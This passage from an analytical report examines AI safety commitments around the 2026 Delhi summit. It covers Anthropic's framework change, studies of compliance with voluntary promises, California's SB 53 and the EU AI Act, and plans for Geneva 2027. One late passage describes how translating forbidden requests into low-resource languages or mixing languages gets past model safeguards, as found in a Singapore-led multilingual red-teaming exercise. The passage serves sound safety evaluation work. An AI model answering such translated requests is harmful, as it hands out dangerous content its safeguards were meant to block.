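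#### Anthropic's change of policy

On 24 February 2026, three days after governments released the Delhi Declaration, Anthropic (2026) replaced its safety framework with a substantially different version. The old framework implied that the company would stop training or deploying a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new one drops that commitment and separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

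Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on safety, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In Seoul, Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its threshold. A framework without a commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did at length. Williams and Freund add that the old framework already had a clause allowing weaker safeguards if competitors lagged behind, and that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. Anthropic has also promised a public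 report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and note that Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

Anthropic published the policy after the summit, so a review in Delhi could not have examined it. But Anthropic's explanation supports one of the better arguments for a review. If a company relaxes its promise because it doubts that its rivals will hold back, it matters whether those rivals are keeping the same promise, and governments at the summit could have asked all of them at once.

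### Whether checking works

The most thorough test of voluntary AI promises covers an earlier set, which 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Ten of those companies also signed the Seoul commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence in documents it had published by the end of 2024.

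The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero on this, including the Seoul signatories Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and Nvidia.

These figures measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. A company can also earn a point for describing a practice well even if it follows it poorly. Most of the White House commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything. Some were also a poor fit for certain signatories, such as the promise to protect weights for companies that build few models of their own.

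The study is good evidence that a small team can check 16 companies against a vague text, but weaker evidence that checking improves behaviour. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so they could not see whether any improved after a low score. They also had no comparable set of officially monitored promises. The White House set up no monitoring, and the average score of 53% is consistent with the view that unchecked promises become less effective, but the companies might have scored the same with official monitoring.

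Events around the Seoul commitments offer a little more evidence that pressure affects companies. The Paris deadline seems to have had some effect, and so does the parliamentarians' letter, since Google named its outside testers when the letter was about to appear. Neither case shows that pressure made a company test a model more thoroughly or hold one back.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report on each one, for example after six months. India could have asked the 20 Seoul signatories for such a report and published the replies. This would have shown which frameworks were missing and put disputes like Google's on an official record. It would not have settled whether companies had respected their own thresholds, because the Seoul text does not oblige them to open their internal records to a summit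 host.

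## The case for the summit India chose to hold

*Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast interview from June 2026, is the fullest defence of the Delhi summit's approach to safety. Both speakers were close to the summit. Balaraman Ravindran chaired its Safe and Trusted AI working group, and Nidhi Singh, who interviewed him, works at Carnegie India, a think tank that advised another of the working groups. They argue that safety was present in another form, and reject the account that India left the subject behind. A defender of the summit could also argue that India could not have obtained a review of the Seoul commitments, and that regulators are better placed than a summit to carry one out, though neither Singh nor Ravindran develops these arguments.

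### Safety in another form

Ravindran treats trust as a broader idea than safety. He thinks a system should be safe and people should be able to see that it is. His idea of trust also covers subjects missing from the Seoul commitments, such as job losses. He considers it a safety problem when an employer hands a role mostly to AI, because he does not think AI is ready to act independently.

He values the New Delhi commitments because a government cannot make sensible policy on jobs until it knows how people in its country use AI, and adoption moves faster in some sectors than in others. The companies hold that information, so he regards their agreement to measure and publish it as a major step.

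He also thinks existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, would have been the wrong opening for a summit in a developing country. He calls it a reasonable topic for people who do not depend on AI for their most basic services. Elsewhere, AI could improve health care, schooling and public administration for very many people, and governments should work out the necessary safeguards as they deploy it. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) took a similar view in October, saying that wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern because India is not yet building the most advanced models. Singh and colleagues go a little further, describing the spread of AI's benefits as a legitimate basis for international cooperation in its own right that need not wait until governments have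 dealt with safety.

The week's discussions did cover safety in the older sense. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. The report discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a particular response if a model reaches a given level of capability. The Seoul commitments are of this kind. Other sessions covered the difficulty of testing models that have outgrown existing benchmarks.

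Ravindran estimates that more than 60 percent of the summit's events concerned "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", but this is not a good measure of how much attention safety received. He offered the figure in conversation and gave no method. It also includes access, which India had assigned to a separate working group, so a session on cheaper computing power could count towards the total. The written notes to the episode drop "access" and apply the same percentage to safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, which is a considerably stronger claim than he made.

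Some people at the summit found the discussion thin even on India's broader definition. Perrigo reports that speakers said little about the threat that AI coding tools pose to India's technology workers. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was "still waiting" for discussions of lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effect on artists.

The larger difficulty is that a repository of tests, a guidance note and statistics about users could all be worthwhile, but they would not show whether Google or Mistral AI had done what it undertook to do in Seoul. Ravindran's point about measurement applies here too, since a review would have measured the conduct of the companies whose models developing countries are about to use in clinics and schools. Those countries have at least as much reason as rich ones to want that information.

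By June 2026, AI systems could find flaws in software and exploit them in several steps, which he calls alarming if countries are complacent. He adds that India has to rely on somebody else's frontier model to defend itself. Cyberattacks are among the risks that company safety frameworks are supposed to cover. So he answers the critics who said that Delhi ignored safety, but not the complaint about unchecked promises.

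### Whether India could have obtained a review

On 20 February 2026, the day before governments released the Delhi Declaration, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Eleven of the 20 Seoul signatories are American and three are Chinese, and China was nearly absent from the summit. If India had wanted governments to examine the companies together, it would have had to do so without the United States and China, the two governments that matter most.

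Two researchers whom Perrigo interviewed were pessimistic about coordination in general. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, said that full global agreement on governing AI was "a far cry from reality". She sees the problem as giving countries and companies a reason to sit down together while they compete for power and profit. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that nothing forces the United States and China to take part in a global conversation or wait for anyone else's opinion, because companies develop frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China. Singh and colleagues likewise see little appetite for an AI watchdog modelled on the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites.

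Ravindran's account of the negotiations provides more direct evidence. He says companies did not push back much, but officials had also kept the commitments "lightweight" in the guarantees they required. Two companies, which he does not name, still declined to sign, and in his words this sidetracked the process. Governments were cautious too. The guidance note on AI governance was endorsed by 22 countries, but he believes almost none would have endorsed it if it had been prescriptive. If two companies would not promise usage statistics and language tests, others would probably have refused a public examination of their safety record.

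But most of these remarks concern new rules or new institutions, and a review needed neither. The companies had already agreed to the Seoul text. India could have asked them for progress reports without a consensus among governments or a line in the Declaration that the United States could reject. The concentration Leicht describes also means that a host has only a few companies to question. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all spoke in Delhi on 19 February. After Sam Altman of OpenAI said there that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, it would have been natural to ask him about his company's thresholds.

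The American position may also have been softer than Kratsios's best-known sentence suggests. Brookings notes that in the same speech he called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity". It also reads the American signature on the Delhi Declaration as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing binding international rules and new global bodies. On that reading, a review of voluntary promises would be acceptable to Washington.

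The signature is weak evidence for this, since the Declaration asked nothing of American companies. Better evidence arrived seven months later. On 29 September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), leading technology companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary accord with four layers of control over frontier models:

- internal monitoring of what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release;
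- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- oversight by an independent committee of the company's board.

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended, and all six companies are among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments. The American government evidently does not object in principle to outsiders checking voluntary safety promises. But the companies' own government made this arrangement in Washington, so it is weak evidence of how the same officials would have reacted in February to an assessment published by India.

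A joint review by governments was therefore probably out of reach, but India could have carried out a modest one alone, at some risk. Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements at the summit at more than $200 billion, and Google and OpenAI were involved in some of the largest projects. India was also trying to get as many governments as possible to sign its Declaration. Publicly asking the same companies to account for themselves could have put some of the investment or signatures at risk, which is an understandable reason to avoid a review.

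### Whether regulators should do the checking

India had no special standing to check whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments. Britain and South Korea had obtained those commitments, and Singh and colleagues list India among the notable absentees from the Seoul Declaration, which leaders endorsed at the same summit. By February 2026, lawmakers in California and the European Union had also turned parts of the Seoul text into legal duties, with officials to enforce them.

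California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

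The duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, details how they can show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety chapter closely resembles the Seoul text.

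| Promise in Seoul | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before release | Company must publish a summary of its assessment by the time of release | Act requires an assessment; under the code, a report goes to the Commission by the time of release |
| Set risk thresholds | Company must publish thresholds of its own choosing | Under the code, company sets its own |
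| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | No general duty, but the company must follow its own framework | Under the code, company goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Report to the public | Framework and release reports are public | Under the code, summaries are public only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Explain the part played by outsiders | Company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Code calls for outside evaluation in many cases; details go to the Commission |

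These laws fill some of the gaps that made the Seoul promises hard to judge. SB 53, for example, now requires large developers to publish a model's safety report by the time they release the model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after release.

The coverage is uneven, however. SB 53's revenue test probably excludes smaller signatories such as Magic, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai. The AI Act covers any company that puts a sufficiently powerful model on the European market, wherever it is based, but the code's more specific duties apply only to companies that sign it. By August 2025, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, Meta had refused, and no Chinese developer had signed. Mistral AI had published no framework that METR counted under the Seoul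 commitments, but the code requires it to have one for any model powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, shows how a company can connect voluntary commitments and legal requirements. The page groups the company's practices by topic, such as risk identification, outside testing and public reports, and lists the related voluntary commitments under each. The Seoul commitments appear under five topics. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks good practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

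This division exposes a weakness in leaving the matter to regulators. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A Californian official enforcing SB 53 would presumably look at the compliance framework, and would have no reason to ask whether the change to the other document was consistent with a promise made in Seoul. Anthropic's page does not settle that question either, since it lists what the company does under each heading but not where it might have fallen short.

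India also gets only part of the benefit, because its officials can read whatever California obliges companies to publish, but the fuller reports made under the European code go to the Commission. A summit could have compiled the public material for countries that have no such law and asked companies outside both systems for the same information. The new laws therefore make a summit review less necessary for the largest American developers than it was in 2024, but they do much less to replace one for the signatories that had published nothing.

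### What has happened since Delhi

Signatories of the New Delhi commitments have until the next summit to publish their usage data, so none is late yet. At least two had begun publishing such data before they signed. Anthropic launched its Economic Index, a series on how people use its models at work, in February 2025, a year before the Delhi summit. It has published six reports, each based on millions of anonymised conversations, and releases the underlying dataset. It lists the series as work related to the commitments. OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT in September 2025. For these two companies, the commitment mostly meant continuing existing work, and it will matter more for signatories that had published little usage data.

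The Trusted AI Commons was still in preparation in June 2026. According to Singh and Ravindran, the organisers had begun to gather material and expected to announce the repository soon, but governments had not committed enough money for it to develop its own tests. Ravindran hopes that the next host will obtain firmer commitments of resources.

The promise on language testing is closer to the Seoul agenda than it first appeared. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief the Frontier Model Forum published on 7 July, covers testing models in many languages for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks. It cites the New Delhi commitments as recognition that such testing is inadequate.

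Developers do most of their safety training in English, so someone who translates a forbidden request into a language with little training data, or mixes two languages in one prompt, may get an answer that the model would have refused to give in English. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Automated grading was also unreliable. It differed most from the judgement of human experts in Japanese and in Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak.

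The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that native speakers who also know the relevant science write the tests, and that results be reported separately for each language. It also wants testers to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already find out in that language, not only whether it refuses. A company that did this would carry out the first Seoul promise, to assess severe risks, more thoroughly than one that tested only in English. This is the best support so far for Ravindran's view that Delhi's priorities and frontier safety overlap. But the Forum has only recommended these tests, and it acknowledges in its brief that public tests for these risks are still mostly in English.

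India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, returned to the subject the same day at the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He said that India was committed to AI that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", which restored the word missing from the Delhi Declaration. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as principles reflected in the Delhi summit, and said that developing countries must first close their capacity gaps to take a meaningful part in governing AI. He described the UN as the foremost place for reaching global agreement. The report does not mention what companies had promised at any summit.

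Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In an early sign of support for India's approach, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider welcomed the focus on people, planet and progress in *From New Delhi to Geneva* in February 2026. The official theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government has two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", and wants initiatives that last beyond the event. It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, to lead the work. According to the same announcement, sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes. Neither the announcement nor *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications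 office, mentions a review of company promises.

*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) summarises advice to Switzerland from a roundtable that two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate and from 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation, and the summary recommends a few practical products with "a credible follow-up mechanism". That mechanism would apply to the Geneva summit's own products, so it might not cover the Seoul commitments. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a separate international workshop where five regional groups considered which forms of accountability would make summit commitments meaningful.

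The Swiss agenda is not final. BAKOM says the organisers have left room for new developments, and they are inviting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to hold preparatory events before June 2027.
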